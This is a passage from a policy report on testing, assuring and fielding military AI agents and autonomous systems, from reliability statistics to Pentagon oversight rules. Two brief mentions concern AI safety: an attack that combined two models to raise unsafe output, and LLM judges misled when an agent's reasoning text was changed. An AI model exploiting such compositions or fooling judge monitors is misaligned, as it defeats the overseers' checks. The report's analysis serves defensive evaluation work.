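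> 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60 percent

An agent's errors are seldom independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent doing 50-step tasks makes no errors on four tasks out of five, but gets only 95 percent of the steps right on the fifth. It still averages 99 percent per step, and it completes 82 percent of all tasks without an error, but only 8 percent of the hard ones. From the 99 percent average alone, a tester can conclude only that between 50 and 99 percent of tasks are free of errors.

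Dependence between steps can also push the result below 60 percent, because each step uses the output of earlier ones. If clutter from earlier steps reduces the success rate to 97 percent for each of the last 25, the agent gets all 50 right only 36 percent of the time. If it misreads a grid reference in step 3, it may spend the remaining 47 steps planning a route to the wrong village, and each step may pass a check against its own input. An agent that reviews its work may notice the mistake, correct it and still produce the right route.

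Testers therefore have to run whole tasks and count each one as a single trial. Twenty runs of 50 steps each without a failure put the failure rate per task below about 14 percent with 95 percent confidence. A team that treated the 1,000 steps as independent trials would claim a limit of 0.3 percent per step and could badly overstate what the tests showed.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Testers retest ordinary software after a declared change, such as a new version, but an agent with a memory can start behaving differently without any declared change. Suppose a route-planning agent reads a single report in its first week that a bridge looks weak, stores "bridge unsafe" in its memory, and avoids the bridge for months. Its version number has not changed since the test, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again.

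Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem on a ship, where an agent keeps the picture of surrounding vessels up to date from one watch to the next. The relieving officer inherits the agent's inferences together with its observations and can't tell them apart. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the test results valid but remove the continuity the crew wanted.

One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as approved and give both the same requests. If the fielded agent avoids the bridge in 15 of 20 runs and the copy avoids it in 2 of 20, something in the fielded agent's memory has changed its behavior. Testers can't tell from the comparison whether the change is a mistake, because the bridge may really be unsafe. To find out, they need a record of where each remembered item came from. Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems rarely keep such records.

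Correcting the memory can be difficult too. If an engineer inspects the bridge and finds it sound, someone has to correct the original entry and everything the agent derived from it, including summaries it has sent to other agents. If this takes two days, the correction will come too late for a convoy leaving tonight.

### Agents that work together

Testing a vehicle's brake and camera separately helps predict how the vehicle will behave because engineers specify the signals between them. Agents, however, often exchange messages in ordinary language that nobody specified in advance. Suppose one agent proposes the fastest route for a departure at 20:00, and another arranges for a patrol to guard that route from 22:00. Each result is valid by itself, but together they leave the vehicle unguarded at departure, which no test of either agent alone would reveal.

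Uncertainty can disappear as text passes along a chain of agents. For example, the first agent might summarize a scout's "probably clear" as "clear", which the planning agent then treats as a fact. Testers can insert known errors at one point in the chain and record whether later agents catch them, repeat them or make them worse.

In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, cited in a review by Richard and colleagues, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models. Each model alone produced it less than 3 percent of the time. The result shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together. It does not estimate how often a military system would fail, because the researchers chose the combination to cause harm. Other studies in the review found that the software connecting the agents affects performance about as much as the choice of model,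 so a good score for the model is only part of the evidence about the whole system.

### Scoring a summary or a plan

An intelligence summary can make claims its sources don't support or omit something important. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader can check a claim against the sources but must read all the originals to notice what is missing. Testers can measure omissions by planting one decisive fact, such as a sighting of mines, in a set of 100 reports and checking whether it appears in the summary. By the zero-failure rule, if the summaries of 59 independent sets all include the planted fact, testers can be 95 percent confident that the model keeps at least 95 percent of such facts. This result applies only to facts like the planted ones, so a model that always reports mines might still omit a change in a village's mood.

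Plans are harder to score because several may be acceptable. Grading only the final route also misses failures along the way, such as the agent consulting a prohibited source. Reading the full record of a 50-step run takes time, so developers often have another language model grade it. On software tasks, some of these automated judges have come close to human graders. But in the first set of agent records that experts annotated to test such judges, none did well on every type of task. Rewording the grading instructions can also change the judges' verdicts. In another study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent.

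A test team should therefore check an automated judge against human experts on the same records before relying on it. Even then, as the review recommends, the judge is better suited to selecting runs for people to examine than to approving a system.

### Claims that remain supportable

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about such systems, for example that an agent "plans safely". They propose ten narrower claims. Several concern detecting changes in behavior, tracing their causes and correcting them, and others concern groups of agents. Four of the most useful ideas look like this for the route agent:

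| Kind of claim | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mission | The agent proposes routes for one vehicle in one district, from six listed sources | The enemy can change conditions in the district |
| Correct steps | The agent uses only permitted sources and copies coordinates correctly | Graders may miss errors in long records |
| Enforced rules | Software blocks any route that an officer has not approved | Officers may approve routes without checking them |
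| Known variation | At most 1 of 93 independent runs produces an unacceptable route | The result covers only the tasks and memory in the test |

The enforced rule has the strongest support because engineers can verify the software that blocks violations without understanding the model, as they can with the supply vehicle's runtime monitor. They can't do this for "avoid needless risk" because nobody can write it as a precise condition.

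All four claims depend on methods that need further work. Many of the candidate methods are described only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The study is based on a document review and about a dozen interviews. It included no tests, so its finding that agents weaken the eight assumptions is an inference, and the size of the effect was not measured. The study also had no access to classified programs, which may have solved some of these problems.

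The review does not assess methods for showing that human supervision works, although supervision is the main safeguard the department cites for Agent Network. Testers would have to measure its effectiveness with the methods described for operators. A high approval rate by itself may mean either that the options are good or that officers have stopped reading them.

### Buying a closed model

The Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) relies heavily on commercial companies and the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI. A customer who uses a closed model through the supplier's interface can send requests and record the answers, but usually can't examine the model's internals or training data.

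Without a language model's training data, testers cannot use some of the methods described earlier, including set-difference coverage and checking that the test questions were not among the training examples. If the model was trained on much of the public internet, its training data may include any published exam. Testers can write new questions, but if the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier receives a copy of each one. Running the model on a government network avoids this.

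*The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, by the industry body techUK, warns buyers that "if you cannot characterise these failures yourself, you rely on the vendor." But in July 2026, two vendors, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed failures in their own programs for evaluating models.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has published the most detailed proposals for this problem in British national security. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, based them on 28 interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They recommend that supplier and customer jointly complete a "system card", which then serves as the assurance case. It has six parts:

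- a summary for senior decision-makers
- the mission and its legal basis
- the supply chain, including the origin of the data and models
- performance and security
- ethical considerations
- plans for monitoring and review

The people who fill in the card should not judge it. Powell and Oswald also want the customer to run its own performance tests in most cases, because a supplier can't fully reproduce the conditions of use. For the route agent, the supplier might report how well the model answers general questions about maps, but only the unit can test it on the district's patrol reports.

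If a supplier won't volunteer information, Powell and Oswald propose using the contract to obtain it. The contract can allow audits and spot checks, including by an independent party. A supplier worried about trade secrets can let inspectors see its material in a protected setting, such as escrow, where a trusted third party holds it. The contract can also require evidence of where the data came from, reports of faults, and a saved copy of the system as it was when harm occurred. The saved copy is especially valuable for agents. If the supply vehicle drives into an ambush, investigators need the model, the memory and the retrieved reports from that evening, all of which may have changed by the next morning.

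These terms help only a customer with enough bargaining power to get them, and Powell and Oswald acknowledge that suppliers often have the stronger position. If a supplier refuses, the customer must complete as much of the card as it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The proposals also predate current agents. Powell and Oswald want the card updated whenever the supplier changes or retrains the system, but an agent's memory changes daily, and they left continuously learning systems for later trials.

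Two years later, *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how well British organizations could do this work. Based on 15 interviews, it reports that national security bodies assure AI mostly in-house. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ has built Bailo, a repository where each model's record goes through a technical review and a policy review. Interviewees described AI assurance in defense as "nascent", and several considered outside help critical because the armed forces lack skills and resources. The Ministry of Defence has set up a Model Arena, where suppliers compete by demonstrating their models on defense tasks. This lets the ministry compare products on the same task, although a supplier can prepare for a competition in ways that don't improve its model's performance in the field.

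Outside assessors need enough access to the model to check the supplier's claims independently. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* calls for common rules that would give them this access while protecting the model from theft and manipulation. Some early evidence suggests that outside assessment finds real problems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) used interviews and scored criteria to assess a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, and found issues specific to each. Neither tool was an agent or faced an adversary trying to deceive it.

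A customer may also have to replace the model. In March 2026, CBS News reported that the Pentagon had six months to remove Anthropic's products after designating the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic was challenging in court. The military was still using the products in Iran. When a unit replaces the model inside its route agent, its evidence about the quality of routes and summaries no longer applies, and testers have to repeat those tests. The proof that software blocks unapproved routes still holds if the blocking program runs outside the model and belongs to the customer.

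## The decision to field a system

An assurance case sets out how much doubt remains about the supply vehicle, but somebody still has to decide whether to send it out. In a fielding decision, an official accepts the remaining risk, names the uses it covers and sets a time when the acceptance ends. For the daytime route examined earlier, the approval might read:

> The vehicle may carry supplies on this route by day, at up to 10 km/h, with the monitor switched on. The approval ends after six months, after any change to the detector, or after a collision with a person.

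If the approval didn't specify a route, a platoon could take the vehicle into a forest where nobody has tested it. An approval that never expired would still apply after developers had replaced the detector.

Testers may show that a driverless vehicle hits fewer than 1 in 500 soldiers, but they can't determine whether that rate is acceptable. That depends on what the unit would do without the vehicle, such as send a driver through an ambush. The decision to field it therefore belongs to someone responsible for both risks.

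### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms such as the supply vehicle, even though the vehicle can kill a soldier. It would apply if the unit fitted the vehicle with a machine gun that selected its own targets.

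Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Before fielding, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that trained operators can understand it and switch it off. They also check that lawyers have reviewed it, that somebody will monitor it in use, and that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

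The main exemption from this senior review is for supervised weapons that target materiel, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks. A missile-defense battery could qualify, although the Patriot shootdowns show that such batteries can kill friendly aircrew. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive separately requires realistic testing, even for weapons that have an exemption or waiver.

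The directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it sets no maximum failure rate. It makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Its rules on retesting refer to a system's operating state, which is what the system is doing at a given moment. An armed vehicle might be searching, tracking, waiting for approval or firing. If an update adds a state in which the vehicle fires at targets reported by another vehicle, testers may have to examine how it behaves in that state. If an update lets the vehicle go straight from tracking to firing, they may have to repeat the operational test of the whole system. DOT&E decides when these requirements apply.

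This scheme suits hand-written software better than a trained model. Retraining a detector may change which people the weapon fires at without adding a state or a path between states. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring tests of changed software to confirm that critical safety features still work, but it doesn't specify how many trials are enough.

The directive counts any weapon in operational use as fielded, including one from a prototyping project, so officials can't avoid these rules by calling a weapon a prototype. It excludes only tests, exercises and experiments.

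### The rewrite and the 2027 defense bill

Both the directive and the law around it may change, but neither change was final in the latest available accounts. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive. No new version appears to have come out by late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions.

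The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense bill on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, specify testing criteria and create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion. In early October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final bill's contents as undecided.

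The Senate text largely tracks the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Coons and Reed. Under their bill, each approval would last three years and cover "substantially similar" variants. A developer who retrains a model every month would produce 36 versions in that time. The bill separately requires testing after changes, so the three-year limit serves mainly as a backstop. Much would depend on how officials judge similarity, since two versions of a detector can have similar documentation but miss different people.

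Coons and Reed's bill would require the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees the office that brings AI into the force, to verify a system before development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary would consult the vice chairman on the fielding decision. DOT&E would be an outside check, because the bill makes its director responsible for ensuring that every covered system works against an adapting enemy. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

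### The case for speed

Supporters of faster fielding assume that people die when systems are delayed. A base without a working defense against drones remains in danger while officials study one. The Department of War cites an inspector general's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations exposed to drones. This finding supports their premise but also shows that testing was not the only source of delay. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) describes a law that allows a base to receive protected status only if it has one of nine types of mission, such as nuclear deterrence. Faster testing would not help a base that lacks the legal authority to act against drones.

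The next premise is that the enemy adapts, so a long test may measure performance against equipment the enemy no longer uses. The usual example is Ukraine, where units try new drones in combat and tell manufacturers what fails, and both sides have repeatedly changed their equipment in response to radio jamming. If the jamming changes every two months, a six-month test will be out of date before it ends.

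This experience is weaker evidence about the safety of a force's own soldiers. A crew notices at once when a drone loses its signal, but seldom records how many friendly soldiers the drone passed without attacking. Without that number, nobody can estimate how often the drone would attack a friendly soldier.

Supporters also argue that developers can fix faults once a system is in use. The Pentagon's Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, relies partly on this idea. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as writing that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". The idea is most convincing when a failure does little harm and is easy to see, as when a small drone misses an empty truck.

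The clearest official statement of the case for fielding systems sooner is a memo on counter-drone systems that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If another service or agency has relevant test results or has already cleared a configuration or use, officials must use that work to speed up their own approval. When tests point to low or manageable risk, they are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that units can use the system while others finish the documentation.

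The memo also keeps some limits. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, so it may still be able to retest after an important update. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo doesn't authorize compromises to the safety of the public or service members. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) adds that the counter-drone task force will keep technical data and common hazard assessments for all such reviews.

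Sharing test results makes sense if the tests are comparable. The Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria* records that the task force adopted common guidelines in March 2026 and later published them in full. But a jammer that works safely on a desert range might interfere with a nearby hospital's radios when used at a city base, so someone still has to judge whether the two settings count as the same use.

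The memo's rules for refusals are less balanced. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, but the published accounts describe no similar duty for one who approves. In a corrected copy dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. It is reasonable to consider the harm from delay, but an official who must justify only refusals has a personal reason to approve. Requiring a signed risk estimate for both decisions would remove that bias.

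### The case for independent testing first

Some faults can kill people before anyone finds and repairs them. Suppose an army fields 60 supply vehicles with the same detector, and each meets ten soldiers a day. A fault that causes a collision in 1 of 1,000 encounters will injure or kill someone about every 40 hours. If investigators take a week to find the cause and developers take another week to repair it, the vehicles will hit about eight more people in that time unless the army stops using them.

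Fielding can also reveal problems that a test of the equipment alone would miss. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that two incidents in February 2026 led to airspace closures in Texas. In one, according to a column in The Cipher Brief, a counter-drone laser near El Paso fired at party balloons. The task force and other federal agencies afterwards tested an Army laser in New Mexico, partly to work out how to communicate about using such weapons safely. They could have practiced this communication before the closures. The balloon incident also shows why tests should include harmless objects that look like targets.

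Another argument is that developers shouldn't evaluate their own systems, because they want them to succeed and tend to test the conditions they thought of during design. According to National Law Review, one office under Project Agincourt is to handle both technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task force is to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Soldiers in that task force have a strong interest in equipment that works, since their lives may depend on it. But an organization that is supposed to deploy a system quickly also has a reason to judge the results good enough, so an outside tester should at least be able to see the data.

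Fielded systems are also hard to recall. Once the supply vehicle replaces human drivers, the unit may move those drivers to other jobs, and withdrawing the vehicle would then leave soldiers without ammunition. The Pentagon allowed six months for removing Anthropic's products, which suggests that software can be hard to withdraw too.

### Which facts would decide

Much of this dispute is about quantities that testers and commanders can estimate. Suppose ambushes kill one driver every two months, and the supply vehicle would meet 400 soldiers in its path each month. If every collision kills, using the vehicle would save lives as long as it hits fewer than 1 in 800 of them (0.5 ÷ 400). The developers believe the rate is 1 in 2,000, or one death every five months. A skeptical tester thinks it may be 1 in 200, or two deaths a month.

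A test of 1,000 runs, under conditions sampled from the route, takes a week of driving day and night. Suppose the vehicle passes if it fails at most once. It then has a 91 percent chance of passing if the developers are right and a 4 percent chance if the skeptic is. Ambushes kill an average of 0.12 drivers during that week, but if the skeptic is right, fielding the vehicle would cause 1.5 extra deaths every month. If there is even a 1 in 10 chance that the skeptic is right, the test can be expected to save more lives within a month than are lost during the week of testing.

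The 22-month test of all 32 combinations would be much harder to justify, because 11 drivers would die during it. The calculation gives equal weight to the lives of drivers and foot soldiers, and it depends on how closely the test range resembles the route. But it shows that a unit can have good reason to run a short test even if it rejects the longest one.

Other facts matter too:

| Fact | Supports fielding early | Supports testing first |
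|---|---|---|
| Harm from waiting | Drones already attack the base every week | No unit faces the threat yet |
| Visibility of faults | The crew sees each failure at once | The system rarely mistakes a friend for an enemy |
| Speed of repair | Developers can update every copy overnight | A repair takes months to reach every unit |
| Ease of withdrawal | The old equipment is still available | The unit has given up its drivers |

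These facts can lead to different decisions about two defenses on the same base. A radio receiver that detects drones only gives warnings, so the base can use it while testing continues, as long as nobody fires on those warnings alone. A laser near an airport can harm people on its first day of use, so independent tests are worth some delay even when the drone threat is real.

### Oversight in 2026

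The offices that would supply independent evidence have been losing capacity. DOT&E lost staff in 2025, before the proposed two-thirds cut to its budget. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), two members of Congress demanded answers in August 2026 after the office removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon said that cuts to the office would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. Removing the reports makes it harder for outside researchers, and for soldiers who want to know about their own equipment, to check whether officials acted on a bad result, though it doesn't by itself stop testers from informing commanders.

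In GAO's October 2026 review of ten Pentagon AI projects, four officials told auditors that their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, KJZZ reports. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The auditors selected the projects, and some were at an early stage, so these shares don't describe the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects as a whole.

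The department has also fallen behind on its own plan. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in its strategy for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials explained that they had prioritized other work, including guidance on generative AI, and were unlikely to hire more people while their office was being restructured.

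The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on older recommendations, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports.

In January, Hegseth argued more generally for moving quickly, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University disputes that contrast, and told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. For the supply vehicle, Daniels is right about many faults, since a detector that misses soldiers also makes the vehicle less useful to the platoon. But testing takes time, and GAO's findings don't show how much additional testing would be worth the delay.

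Some oversight continues. In April 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General began examining how the services carry out the counter-drone task force's policies on testing, buying and using these systems (*Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026).

### Retesting and monitoring after fielding

When developers update the supply vehicle's detector, testers can start by running recorded scenes through both versions. Suppose the old version misses a soldier in 20 of 500 scenes. The new version detects the soldier in 12 of those 20 but misses soldiers in five scenes the old one handled. Total misses fall from 20 to 13, but if all five new misses involve prone soldiers in ponchos by day, the update has made the approved route more dangerous. Testers should therefore examine the scenes where the new version did worse before they compare totals,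 then repeat the relevant trials on the range.

They can do this only if they know what has changed. Under Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A human must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

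In task-by-task certification, an official approves each use separately as the evidence for it becomes available. The supply vehicle's approvals might look like this:

| Task | Decision | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supply runs on the tested route by day | Approved for six months | Monitoring data for renewal |
| The same route at night | Trials under supervision only | 2,995 clean runs in each of eight night combinations |
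| Carrying wounded soldiers | Not approved | Tests with stretcher bearers around the vehicle |

Approving each task separately lets the unit use the vehicle before testers have evaluated it on every task. The approvals still depend on each other, because all three tasks use the same detector. An update that improves night driving could worsen daytime driving, so each approval should name the software version it covers.

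Monitoring has to detect such a change before many people are hurt, and near misses help because they are more common than collisions. Suppose the approved vehicle stops less than a meter from a soldier in 1 of 100 encounters and hits the soldier in 1 of 2,000, and an unnoticed fault then doubles both rates. In 1,000 encounters, the expected number of near misses rises from 10 to 20. If the unit investigates whenever it counts 17 or more, it has a 78 percent chance of detecting the change and a 3 percent chance of a false alarm. The expected number of collisions rises only from 0.5 to 1, so the unit would need about 20,000 encounters to detect the change as reliably by counting collisions. The method fails if a fault causes collisions without near misses, as when the vehicle never brakes because its detector didn't detect the soldier.

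The repository in the Senate committee's bill could collect this kind of evidence from many units, so that one unit could learn from a near miss in another that uses the same software. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the agencies it spoke with did not regularly collect and share lessons from acquiring AI.

A useful incident record includes the software version, the task, the conditions and what the supervisor did. It also needs the number of ordinary encounters, so analysts can calculate an incident rate. Supervisors may not report their own mistakes if they expect punishment, so the vehicle should log its stopping distances automatically.
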